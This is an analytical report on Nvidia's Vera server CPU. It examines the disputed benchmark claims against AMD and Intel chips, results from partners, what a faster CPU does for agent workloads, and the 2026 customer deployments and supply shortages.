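ServeTheHome called Nvidia's data cherry-picked and objected in particular to the use of the EPYC 9755. AMD sells other Turin chips that are faster per core or have higher throughput. The 9755 runs at up to 4.1 GHz, while AMD's F-series chips have fewer cores and reach 5 GHz. The versions with higher throughput have 192 cores.

The F-series objection matters less than one might expect, because ServeTheHome allowed for a clock speed about 20 per cent higher and still put Vera ahead on every integer test. But it wrongly treated the charts as single-threaded results. In a single-threaded test, one program runs on an otherwise idle chip, with more power and cache available than on a fully loaded one. Nvidia's per-core figures come from fully loaded chips, so they don't show which core is faster when it runs alone.

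The choice of compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, also affects the comparison. Nvidia used the same version of the GCC compiler for both servers. ServeTheHome found published results of more than 1,000 for two EPYC 9755s with AMD's own compiler, and more than 1,200 for AMD's denser chips. Against a score of 1,000, Vera's 3 per cent lead per server would become an 8 per cent deficit, and its lead per core would fall to about 1.35x.

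Nvidia's result may also understate what Vera can do, because Nvidia used the GCC 15.2 compiler. Larabel (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*, wrote that programs optimised for Vera's cores need GCC 16.1 or later.

As of July, Nvidia had not published results for floating-point tests, which measure calculations with fractional numbers. These calculations are common in science and engineering. Tom's Hardware found the omission strange because many programs that use them would benefit from Vera's fast memory. It suggested that Nvidia had concentrated on the integer work that agents do and would expect customers to run heavy numerical work on a GPU.

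### The Phoronix tests

The most useful outside evidence is Larabel's review for Phoronix, a website that specialises in Linux hardware tests. Nvidia invited Larabel to its headquarters in Santa Clara and supplied the machine, which had a single Vera with a power limit of 450 watts and ran Nvidia's configuration of Ubuntu Linux. Larabel published the results on 26 May, five days before Nvidia began to advertise the 1.8x figure.

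Larabel compared Vera with Grace, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and several AMD Turin chips. The tests covered code compilation, memory speed, video encoding, Python, Java, file compression and databases. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Vera CPU With 88 Olympus "Arm" Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* that, on average across the tests, Vera was 63 per cent faster than Grace, 55 per cent faster than the Xeon and 10 per cent faster than the EPYC 9575F, a 64-core chip that runs at up to 5 GHz.

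Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU in first round of Linux* pointed out that Vera did not win most of the individual tests outright. It usually came close to AMD's EPYC systems, some of which had two processors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike* reported that Vera and AMD's chips traded the lead in video encoding. Vera's high average owed a lot to very large wins in three tests: LuaJIT, the ClickHouse database and a set of Java programs.

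The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. If a chip is 3 per cent slower than its rival in seven out of ten tests and 50 per cent faster in the other three, its geometric mean is about 11 per cent higher. A buyer whose programs resemble the first seven tests would still find them running slightly slower on that chip.

Results per core also depended on which chip Vera was compared with. Vera was the fastest server chip per core at compiling the Linux kernel, and it finished in 20 seconds, the shortest time Phoronix had measured in that test. But the EPYC 9575F did more work per core when compiling gem5, a hardware simulator. Vera's 10 per cent average lead over that chip is also less impressive because Vera has 24 more cores, although some of the tests do not use them all.

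Nvidia limited the tests to the markets it intended Vera for, and Larabel described them as a small subset of the usual selection. But Larabel already ran these programs on other server chips, so Nvidia had not invented them to suit Vera. The review is good evidence that Vera competes with the best x86 chips of its generation on this kind of work, but much weaker evidence of how it performs on programs that Nvidia left out.

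In its post about the review, Nvidia emphasised a "1.5x overall performance advantage" over a 128-core x86 processor. It did not name the processor, but the figure matches Vera's lead over the Xeon. Further down, Nvidia quoted Vera's 10 per cent lead over AMD's chip, the harder comparison. In its 31 May release, Nvidia wrote that Phoronix had found Vera the fastest overall on agentic workloads, but did not mention its own role in choosing those workloads.

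### Efficiency and density

Phoronix did not test Nvidia's claim that Vera is twice as efficient because, according to Mujtaba, it did not have permission to measure performance per watt. Nvidia made that claim about racks in March, but it did not describe the x86 rack in the comparison or say how much power each rack used.

In the July scores, Vera did 3 per cent more work than the EPYC 9755. Vera is rated at 450 watts and the EPYC at 500, so if both chips ran at those limits, Vera would do about 14 per cent more work per watt. Adding Nvidia's estimates of memory power, about 40 watts for each Vera and 100 for each x86 chip, raises the lead to about 26 per cent. That would be a useful gain but far from double. These figures are rough, because power ratings can differ a lot from actual use and Vera might do better at a lower power setting. A real measurement could change the result considerably.

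The claim of four times the density is easier to assess, because it depends on the number of cores per rack. Nvidia's rack has 22,528 cores, so a rack with a quarter as many has 5,632, or 44 chips with 128 cores each. Many ordinary racks may well be like that, but others hold far more. According to Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon*, AMD says a Dell rack of Turin chips supports more than 27,000 cores, which is a higher density than Vera's.

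### Results from Nvidia's partners

Redpanda, a data-streaming company that works with the New York Stock Exchange, gave the most dramatic figure. When Nvidia launched Vera, Redpanda's chief executive, Alex Gallego, said tests had shown "up to 5.5x lower latency". That figure was relative to AMD's Turin. Redpanda also compared Vera with AMD's older Genoa and Intel's Granite Rapids.

It refers to the 99th percentile of latency, the delay that 99 per cent of operations stay within. A large improvement there does not require a similarly large improvement in speed. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the 99th percentile is proportional to

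1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the number of messages that arrive each second and *μ* is the number that the server can handle. If 90 messages arrive per second and the server can handle 100, the difference is 10. A server that is 1.5 times as fast can handle 150, which makes the difference 60 and the delay six times shorter. Redpanda's result is thus compatible with a chip that is only about 1.5 times as fast, if the slower server was close to its limit.

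Redpanda also measured how quickly cores exchange data. Vera was slower than its rivals when only a few cores took part but much faster with 64, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU in Detail*. This fits Vera's design, which keeps all the cores on one die. ServeTheHome called the tests "third-party (ish)", which is fair because Nvidia supplied the chip and publicised the results.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) was less specific about its six scientific applications. John Cazes, its director of high-performance computing, reported "impressive early results" and praised the speed of each core and the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's March release gave no figures for these results and named no rival chip. According to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), its Horizon supercomputer will have 8,000 Vera CPUs. TACC therefore had good reason to test the chip carefully,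 and it could provide the scientific results that Nvidia has not.

Other companies reported gains both above and below 1.8x. Kinetica, which sells a database, ran its own open-source benchmark on an early Vera board. Vera was about 2.6 times as fast as a 96-core EPYC 9655P overall and faster in all 51 measurements. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Targets Agentic AI With Lower Latency* lists Nvidia's own July figure for ClickHouse, another database, as only 1.2x.

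DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers, tested Vera with its own agent and recorded traffic. It measured "up to 2.2x faster orchestration", according to StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs*. The article wrongly describes this as "doubling Nvidia's claim", since 2.2x means 120 per cent faster, which is less than double the 80 per cent Nvidia claimed.

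That comparison also used an old rival chip. 0dev's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Outperforms Intel Sapphire Rapids by 2.2x* reported that it was Intel's Sapphire Rapids, which is two Xeon generations older than the chips Nvidia named in March, and that a step in running a container took 29 milliseconds on Vera and 64 on the Intel chip. DeepInfra used 20 cores of each processor, so chips with more cores had no advantage. Vera also beat Turin and Granite Rapids, presumably by less.

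The most relevant results for AI developers come from Perplexity and Prime Intellect. Perplexity finished sandbox jobs 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on its existing x86 machines and started many sandboxes at once 1.9 times as fast, Futurum Group reported. Prime Intellect got 30 per cent more reinforcement-learning work out of each Vera CPU than out of each x86 CPU. This whole-chip gain is close to the 24 per cent expected from a 1.8x lead per core over a 128-core EPYC, but the match may be a coincidence because neither company's x86 chip is named.

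These results are probably too favourable overall. Nvidia decided who received early hardware, and a company that found Vera disappointing would have had little reason to announce it. Several of the testers also sell products that run on Vera. On 25 August, Tom's Hardware still described the 1.8x figure as not independently verified, which was accurate because Phoronix and the partners had tested other programs, often against other chips. But their results generally point in the same direction, so Vera's cores probably are fast.

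### AMD's reply

AMD responded in June by comparing racks instead of cores. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) estimates that within a limit of 100 kilowatts, a rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 chips would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras, and a rack of its coming 256-core Venice chips would do 3.30 times as much.

AMD estimated Vera's performance without testing it. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains that the company multiplied old results for Grace by 1.63, the average improvement that Phoronix had found. This assumes that Vera improves on Grace by the same amount in every program, which is very unlikely. AMD then multiplied each server's estimated performance by the number of servers that would fit within the power limit. It acknowledged that the results were directional and not direct measurements.

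The choice of tests also favoured AMD. Five of the six covered server-side Java, web serving, two kinds of in-memory data store and relational databases. Agents depend on such services, but the services can spread requests over as many cores as a chip has. Futurum Group judged that AMD had picked tests that reward core density, just as Nvidia's tests reward fast cores.

Later scores suggest that AMD underestimated Vera. For the sixth test, an older version of SPEC's integer suite, AMD estimated that a rack of EPYC 9965s would be 1.60 times as fast as a Vera rack. It assumed that the rack would hold 85 per cent as many EPYC servers as Vera servers, so each EPYC server would have to be about 1.9 times as fast. In the 2026 version of the suite, AMD's dense Turin servers scored a little over 1,200, about 1.3 times Vera's 925. With those scores, the EPYC rack's lead falls to roughly 10 per cent.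 The two versions contain different programs, so the comparison is only approximate.

AMD tested Venice properly in July, using Nvidia's white paper to guide the configuration. Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results* gives the scores for two-processor servers. The last column divides each score by the number of cores.

| Processor | Cores per chip | Power rating | Score | Per core |
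|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 450 W | 925 | 5.26 |
| AMD Venice, 96 cores | 96 | 600 W | 1,210 | 6.30 |
| AMD Venice, 256 cores | 256 | 600 W | 2,070 | 4.04 |

The 256-core chip did 2.2 times as much work as Vera, and the 96-core chip was 1.2 times as fast per core. Tom's Hardware calculated the per-core lead as 18.8 per cent because it rounded the scores before dividing them. The unrounded scores give 20 per cent, as AMD claimed.

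The two results came from different Venice chips, and the 96-core one was rated at 600 watts, more than any version AMD had listed. The closest listed version is rated at 500 watts. The 96-core server did 31 per cent more work than Vera for 33 per cent more rated power, so the two were about equally efficient before counting memory.

Nvidia's 1.8x claim is out of date as a comparison with "the latest x86 CPU" because Nvidia tested against Turin, not the newer Venice. By AMD's figures, Vera leads the 256-core Venice by about 1.3x per core and has no per-core lead over the 96-core version. These results are unofficial, and AMD chose them as carefully as Nvidia chose its own. Tom's Hardware advised waiting for official results.

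### What a faster CPU does for a whole task

Even if a Vera core really is 1.8 times as fast, an agent's whole task speeds up by less, because the faster core shortens only the CPU work (Amdahl's law). In the earlier example of a 100-second task with 40 seconds of CPU work, a 1.5x speed-up cuts the total to 86.7 seconds, making the whole task 1.15 times as fast. A 1.8x speed-up cuts it to 82.2 seconds, or 1.22 times as fast. The increase in Nvidia's claim from 1.5x in March to 1.8x in May would therefore save only about 4 more seconds on this task.

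The result depends heavily on how much of the task is CPU work. The table shows how long the 100-second task would take at different CPU shares.

| CPU share of the task | CPU 1.5x as fast | CPU 1.8x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 96.7 s | 95.6 s |
| 25 per cent | 91.7 s | 88.9 s |
| 40 per cent | 86.7 s | 82.2 s |
| 80 per cent | 73.3 s | 64.4 s |

Researchers have not found a single typical share. The Amazon training runs that Yan and colleagues studied, in which sandboxes mostly waited for the model, correspond roughly to the first two rows. In those rows, a CPU 1.8 times as fast would save between 4 and 12 per cent of the total time. Agents that run long test suites or search large document collections could be nearer the bottom of the table.

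The CPU share also varies with the hardware, as Raj and colleagues found on their two systems. The system with the stronger GPU also had a different CPU, a 72-core Grace instead of a 64-core Intel chip, so the GPU may not explain the whole difference. A CPU share measured on one machine may not apply to another.

The table also optimistically assumes that all CPU-side work speeds up equally. If the 40 seconds of CPU work in the example shrank only as much as CPU work did when Adiletta and colleagues raised a desktop chip's clock rate, the task would still take about 95 seconds with one agent running, or 90 with eight. Vera may do better, because its wide cores and fast memory should reduce some delays that a higher clock rate cannot, but 82.2 seconds is close to the best case.

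## Did the first deliveries lead to large deployments?

By December 2026, Oracle was renting out standalone Vera servers to its cloud customers, Nvidia was shipping the chip to SpaceXAI, and OpenAI was bringing it into production. Anthropic had not publicly gone beyond evaluating it. The size of these deployments is less clear, because Nvidia and its customers usually announced what Vera would be used for but not how many chips were involved.

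The table shows the furthest stage supported by evidence. In a trial, the customer is testing the chip. A plan is an announcement that the customer will use it, and an order is a signed purchase. A shipment means Nvidia is sending hardware, and a running system does real work for the customer or its users.

| Customer | Furthest stage | Date (2026) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Running system | 27 October | On general sale in its cloud |
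| OpenAI | Shipment, perhaps a running system | 27 October | "Bringing Vera CPUs into production" |
| SpaceXAI | Shipment | 26 August | Listed by Nvidia as receiving chips |
| Anthropic | Trial | May | Evaluating Vera |
| AWS | Order, with one server delivered | 26–27 August | Agreement covers standalone and host Veras |
| CoreWeave | Plan, perhaps a running system | 30 September | Racks announced for its cloud |
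| Meta | Order | 17 February | Standalone Veras expected from 2027 |
| Anyscale | Unclear | 17 November | Named by Nvidia as an adopter |
| German Climate Computing Centre | Plan | 16 November | Chosen for a supercomputer due in 2028 |

Nearly all of this information comes from Nvidia or from joint announcements with its customers. Jensen Huang told shareholders in June that orders for Vera CPUs had begun, according to 郑, but Meta had already agreed in February to buy the chip.

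### Oracle

Of the four companies, Oracle went furthest toward a large deployment. It already planned to deploy hundreds of thousands of Veras when Buck arrived in May, so the server he brought cannot have prompted that plan.

The first Veras to do real work at Oracle were probably hosts for GPUs. Nvidia said in July that Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which each contain 36 Veras, were running at Oracle, CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, 郑 reported. These were presumably early units, because Nvidia did not begin production shipments of Vera Rubin until August.

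By 26 August, Nvidia was also shipping Vera CPUs to Oracle and SpaceXAI, according to its *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Colette Kress mentioned these shipments while discussing Vera as a standalone product, so these were probably standalone chips.

On 27 October, Nvidia and Oracle announced that customers could now rent Vera CPUs as a regular product in Oracle's cloud. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, confirmed that these were standalone Veras. Roach called this a win for Nvidia, which had moved beyond the NVL72 at a major hyperscaler.

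Oracle had therefore met its target of starting in 2026. But a cloud company can put a service on general sale with only a few racks, so the launch does not show how close Oracle was to deploying hundreds of thousands of chips.

The "multi-gigawatt" in the headline refers to the planned expansion of Oracle's Superclusters, which are very large groups of connected machines. GPUs use most of the power in them, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of Vera CPUs. At their highest setting of 450 watts, 200,000 standalone Veras would use 90 megawatts, less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

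Oracle has not chosen Vera for every job either. Roach also reported that Oracle would add clusters that use pairs of Intel Xeon 6 processors as hosts for Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware had tested a Vera server and found that it had far more memory bandwidth than one with two Xeon 6 chips. Oracle presumably had other reasons for offering the Intel version, such as customers whose software needs x86.

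### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI committed to Vera on 24 August, three months after Musk looked inside the first server. Nvidia announced that the division "will deploy" the chip, and two days later Kress listed it among the customers already receiving shipments. (Musk has since decided to rename the division SpaceXSI, with the S and I standing for "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October.)

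SpaceXAI's stated reason for wanting Vera changed between May and August. In May, it was evaluating the chip for reinforcement learning and simulation, which are parts of training. The August announcement was mainly about the agents that people use, and the code, data processing and orchestration those agents require. SpaceXAI may have wanted Vera for both all along, but running agents could need many more CPUs than training, because demand grows with the number of users.

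Mike Nicolls, president of SpaceXAI, said that Vera had the CPU performance and memory bandwidth to handle "enormous amounts" of this work, leaving the GPUs to do what they do best. Nicolls expected better agents and "more useful work from every watt of compute". These are sensible reasons to buy a fast CPU, but they are also Nvidia's usual selling points, and Nicolls cited no results from the evaluation.

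Musk had already made a broader commitment on 4 August, during SpaceX's first earnings call. "Going forward, we've decided to build exclusively on Nvidia," he said, according to Starlust's *SpaceX and Nvidia join hands for the orbital launch*. He explained that SpaceX considered Vera Rubin the best architecture and "the best AI computer", and valued its partnership with Nvidia "on many levels".

This makes a large deployment of Vera more likely, since every NVL72 that SpaceXAI installs will include the chip. It also makes the later announcement about standalone Veras less informative, because a company that has decided to buy its AI hardware from one supplier may choose that supplier's CPU without having found it better than AMD's or Intel's. It is unclear whether Musk meant to include ordinary CPU servers.

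In August, Kress described Cursor, another of Vera's early supporters, as owned by SpaceX, so any Veras that Cursor uses may now be part of SpaceX's purchase.

The August announcement included a plan to put Vera into orbit. SpaceX is developing an AI satellite called Starmind, and the first generation will carry a modified Vera Rubin NVL72. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk wrote on X that the system would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028". SpaceX argues that data centres on the ground are finding it harder to get enough electricity.

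Vera would be a host CPU in the satellite. Nvidia acknowledged that the limits on power, cooling, bandwidth and reliability are very different in orbit, and the companies are still adapting the design. SpaceX is relying on its Starship rocket to carry the satellites. Starship reached orbit for the second time in November 2026, Starlust reported, so a launch in late 2027 is conceivable. Starmind does not affect how many Veras SpaceXAI uses before then.

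### OpenAI

By July, OpenAI was planning a large deployment of Vera Rubin, with Veras as hosts, for later in the year.

The next evidence came in the announcement about Oracle's cloud on 27 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), a summary of the press release, reported that OpenAI was "now bringing Vera CPUs into production". "Production" here means regular service rather than testing, and "bringing into" suggests that OpenAI had the chips but had not finished installing them or moving its software to them.

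24/7 Wall St. called OpenAI the "proof point" for the new systems because it had trained and served GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Oracle's cloud. Those were Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, and Blackwell machines use Grace or x86 host CPUs. The deployment shows that OpenAI can run a very large system in Oracle's cloud, but it provides no evidence about Vera.

OpenAI may be renting its Vera CPUs in Oracle's cloud. If so, adding the two companies' deployments together would count the same machines twice. It is also unclear from the summary whether OpenAI is using Veras as standalone CPUs, as hosts for GPUs, or both.

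Three weeks later, Nvidia named OpenAI, CoreWeave, Meta and the software company Anyscale among the customers adopting Vera. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call on 17 November, lists them in connection with Nvidia's forecast for CPU sales. The list is incomplete, because it omits Oracle, SpaceXAI and AWS.

OpenAI's choice of supplier is not entirely independent, because Nvidia is also one of its investors. Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and was helping to finance their data centres. When an analyst asked Huang about the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said his only regret was not investing more and sooner. Nvidia had also invested in xAI before SpaceX bought it, so it has put money into three of the four companies on Buck's tour.

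Kress disagreed with people who would call this "circular financing", arguing that the developers' own customers were creating the demand. That may be true of AI computing as a whole, but a purchase by a company that Nvidia helps fund is still weaker evidence of demand for Vera than a purchase by a company with no such ties.

### Anthropic

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has ordered or deployed standalone Veras. The last specific description of its plans is Nvidia's statement in May that Anthropic was evaluating the chip. Kress did not mention Anthropic among the customers receiving shipments in August, and it was not one of the four adopters named in November.

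Absence from these lists does not necessarily mean a company rejected Vera. Kress's August list covered only "lead partners", and the November list left out Oracle, which had Vera on general sale. Kress also expected "every major" AI lab to deploy the chip eventually, although a supplier's expectation is weaker evidence than a statement from the customer.

Anthropic might also use Vera CPUs without buying any. It rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, including AWS, and could run its sandboxes on their Vera CPUs as these become available, possibly without an announcement.

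Nvidia's investment in Anthropic evidently did not lead to a quick public commitment to the Vera CPU, so Nvidia's money alone probably does not explain why OpenAI and SpaceXAI moved faster.

### AWS

The largest new agreement was with AWS, which Buck had not visited in May. Kress announced on 26 August that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs between that quarter and the second quarter of Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which ends in July 2028. It would also deploy Vera CPUs, "some integrated with Rubin, other standalone".

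Kress did not give the number of CPUs. If all 2 million GPUs were Rubins in NVL72 racks, they would come with 1 million Veras as hosts. That is an upper limit for the hosts, because some of the GPUs may belong to other generations or sit in machines with x86 CPUs. The standalone Veras could fill only a few racks or many more.

Even a modest purchase of standalone Veras by Amazon would be significant. Amazon has its own CPU, Graviton, so it has little reason to buy them unless it expects Vera to do some jobs better or expects its customers to ask for it.

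On the call, Kress said AWS "is deploying" the hardware, with shipments of Vera starting that quarter. Nvidia was less definite in its blog post the next day, writing that the companies planned "work to bring Vera CPU-based infrastructure to AWS", which could take a long time.

According to the same post, Buck hand-delivered AWS's first Vera server and a Vera Rubin GPU in Seattle to Willem Visser, the vice president in charge of Amazon EC2, AWS's server rental service. Supreeth Sheshadri, who leads hardware engineering for EC2, was also there.

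Nvidia publicised this delivery a day after the agreement. The negotiations must have begun well before AWS had a Vera server of its own, so Nvidia was celebrating a decision AWS had already made. AWS's engineers may have tested the chip earlier on Nvidia's premises.

### CoreWeave, Meta and Anyscale

CoreWeave (2026) announced on 30 September that it would add Vera to its cloud. Each of its racks holds 128 Vera chips, half as many as Nvidia's largest rack, and has 11,264 cores in total. CoreWeave offers the chips as "bare metal", which means a customer gets the whole machine without software dividing it among several users.

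The announcement is inconsistent about timing. In one place CoreWeave "will expand" its range with Vera, and in another the racks are "now on CoreWeave". CoreWeave had at least tried the chip, because it reported that agent sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on an x86 CPU. It did not name the x86 chip, and start-up time also depends on storage and how much software a server has to load, so the result does not mean that Vera's cores are three times as fast.

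An AI developer might rent Veras instead of buying them partly because its demand for CPUs is uneven. According to CoreWeave, a single step in training an agent can require thousands of sandboxes for an hour and then almost none until the next run. A developer that owned enough CPUs for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, whereas a cloud company can rent them to other customers.

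Meta expected standalone Veras no earlier than 2027, so it may have been counted among the adopters in November for chips it had ordered but not yet installed.

Anyscale sells software, based on the open-source program Ray, that spreads AI work across many machines. It is a natural customer for a new CPU because its users often combine CPU and GPU work in one job. But AlphaSense's summary does not specify whether Anyscale is buying Veras, renting them or adapting its software to run on them.

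### Racks for scientific computing

On 16 November, Nvidia announced a version of the Vera rack for scientific computing. It holds 192 CPUs, eight to a tray, with about 300 TB of memory and more than 200 TB/s of total memory bandwidth.

The rack is for simulations that programmers have not adapted to run on GPUs, such as many weather and climate models. A climate simulation divides the atmosphere into blocks, and the processors working on neighbouring blocks must exchange results at every step. Nvidia therefore connects the CPUs with InfiniBand, a fast network that can also do some of the addition as data passes through.

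Nvidia advertised the rack as twice as energy-efficient as x86 CPUs. That figure comes from a projection for a weather model, according to TecAdmin's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Platform* (2026). In an actual test, a simulation of the airflow around a motorcycle, Nvidia measured 1.9 times the performance and 2.4 times the performance per watt of x86 systems. These results begin to fill the gap left in July, when Nvidia published no floating-point scores, but they are also Nvidia's own measurements.

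The first named customer is the German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ), which chose Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5. The French company Bull is building the machine, which will also contain Grace Blackwell systems. DKRZ wants to use it to simulate the global climate at kilometre scale.

TecAdmin reported that HLRE-5 should be available in early 2028. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro plan to ship the scientific racks from early 2027. The racks are therefore separate from the ordinary one- and two-processor servers, which system makers had promised for autumn 2026. They added nothing to the number of Veras in use that year.

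### Demand, revenue and supply

Nvidia's sales figures show that host Veras reached customers in large numbers before the end of 2026. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia said hyperscalers put the systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

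On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, and that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At those rates, $20 billion corresponds roughly to half a gigawatt, or about 175,000 GPUs with nearly 90,000 Vera CPUs as hosts. The real number of CPUs could easily be half or twice that, because the mix of equipment varies.

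Sales of standalone Vera CPUs are harder to estimate. In May, Kress forecast nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue for the year. In August, she instead cited demand for "approximately $20 billion in total server CPUs", which becomes revenue only when Nvidia can deliver the chips. She added that Grace had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months. If the $20 billion includes Grace, Vera's share is smaller.

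At Wolfe Research's estimate of $5,000 a chip, the 200,000 Veras in Oracle's plan would cost $1 billion before memory and other parts. Nvidia would need many customers of that size to reach $20 billion from standalone Veras.

Kress led the November call as interim chief executive, because Huang had resigned on 12 November, as Fortune (2026) reported.

According to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*, Kress told analysts that demand for CPUs far exceeded supply and that she expected total CPU revenue to more than double in the 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028. Nvidia had made the same forecast three months earlier, in August.

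The shortage affects all of Nvidia's main products. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales could double in the 2028 financial year, but the company expected growth of only about 70 per cent because it could not obtain enough parts. That would leave about 15 per cent of demand unmet. Nvidia also said that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that financial year. In November, it raised its growth forecast to about 75 per cent.

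Memory is one of the main difficulties. In August, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions" and said the AI boom was causing much of the scarcity. A fully equipped Vera uses 1.5 TB of memory, so a shortage can delay a server even when the processor is ready. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion in October, and Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

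Nvidia was also trying to get more silicon wafers, substrates (the bases on which manufacturers mount chips) and advanced packaging, which joins several dies into one processor. Vera needs all three because it has six dies. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates and with SPIL for packaging, IT Masters Mag reported.

Nvidia may have to divide its supply of Vera CPUs between standalone systems and NVL72 racks. Each Vera in an NVL72 helps Nvidia sell two Rubin GPUs, which are worth far more than the CPU. If Veras ran short, Nvidia would have a strong financial reason to fill the racks first, though it has not said that it does this. According to AlphaSense, Nvidia told analysts that it allocated products to customers who had a finished data centre and enough capital to use them, and that everyone paid the same price.

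The shortage makes it hard to judge how popular the standalone chip is. Customers may be deploying few Veras because Nvidia cannot make enough, in which case the numbers should rise as supply improves. But buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, or place similar orders with several suppliers, and then cancel some of the orders. Nvidia's statement that demand far exceeds supply is consistent with both real unmet demand and inflated orders.
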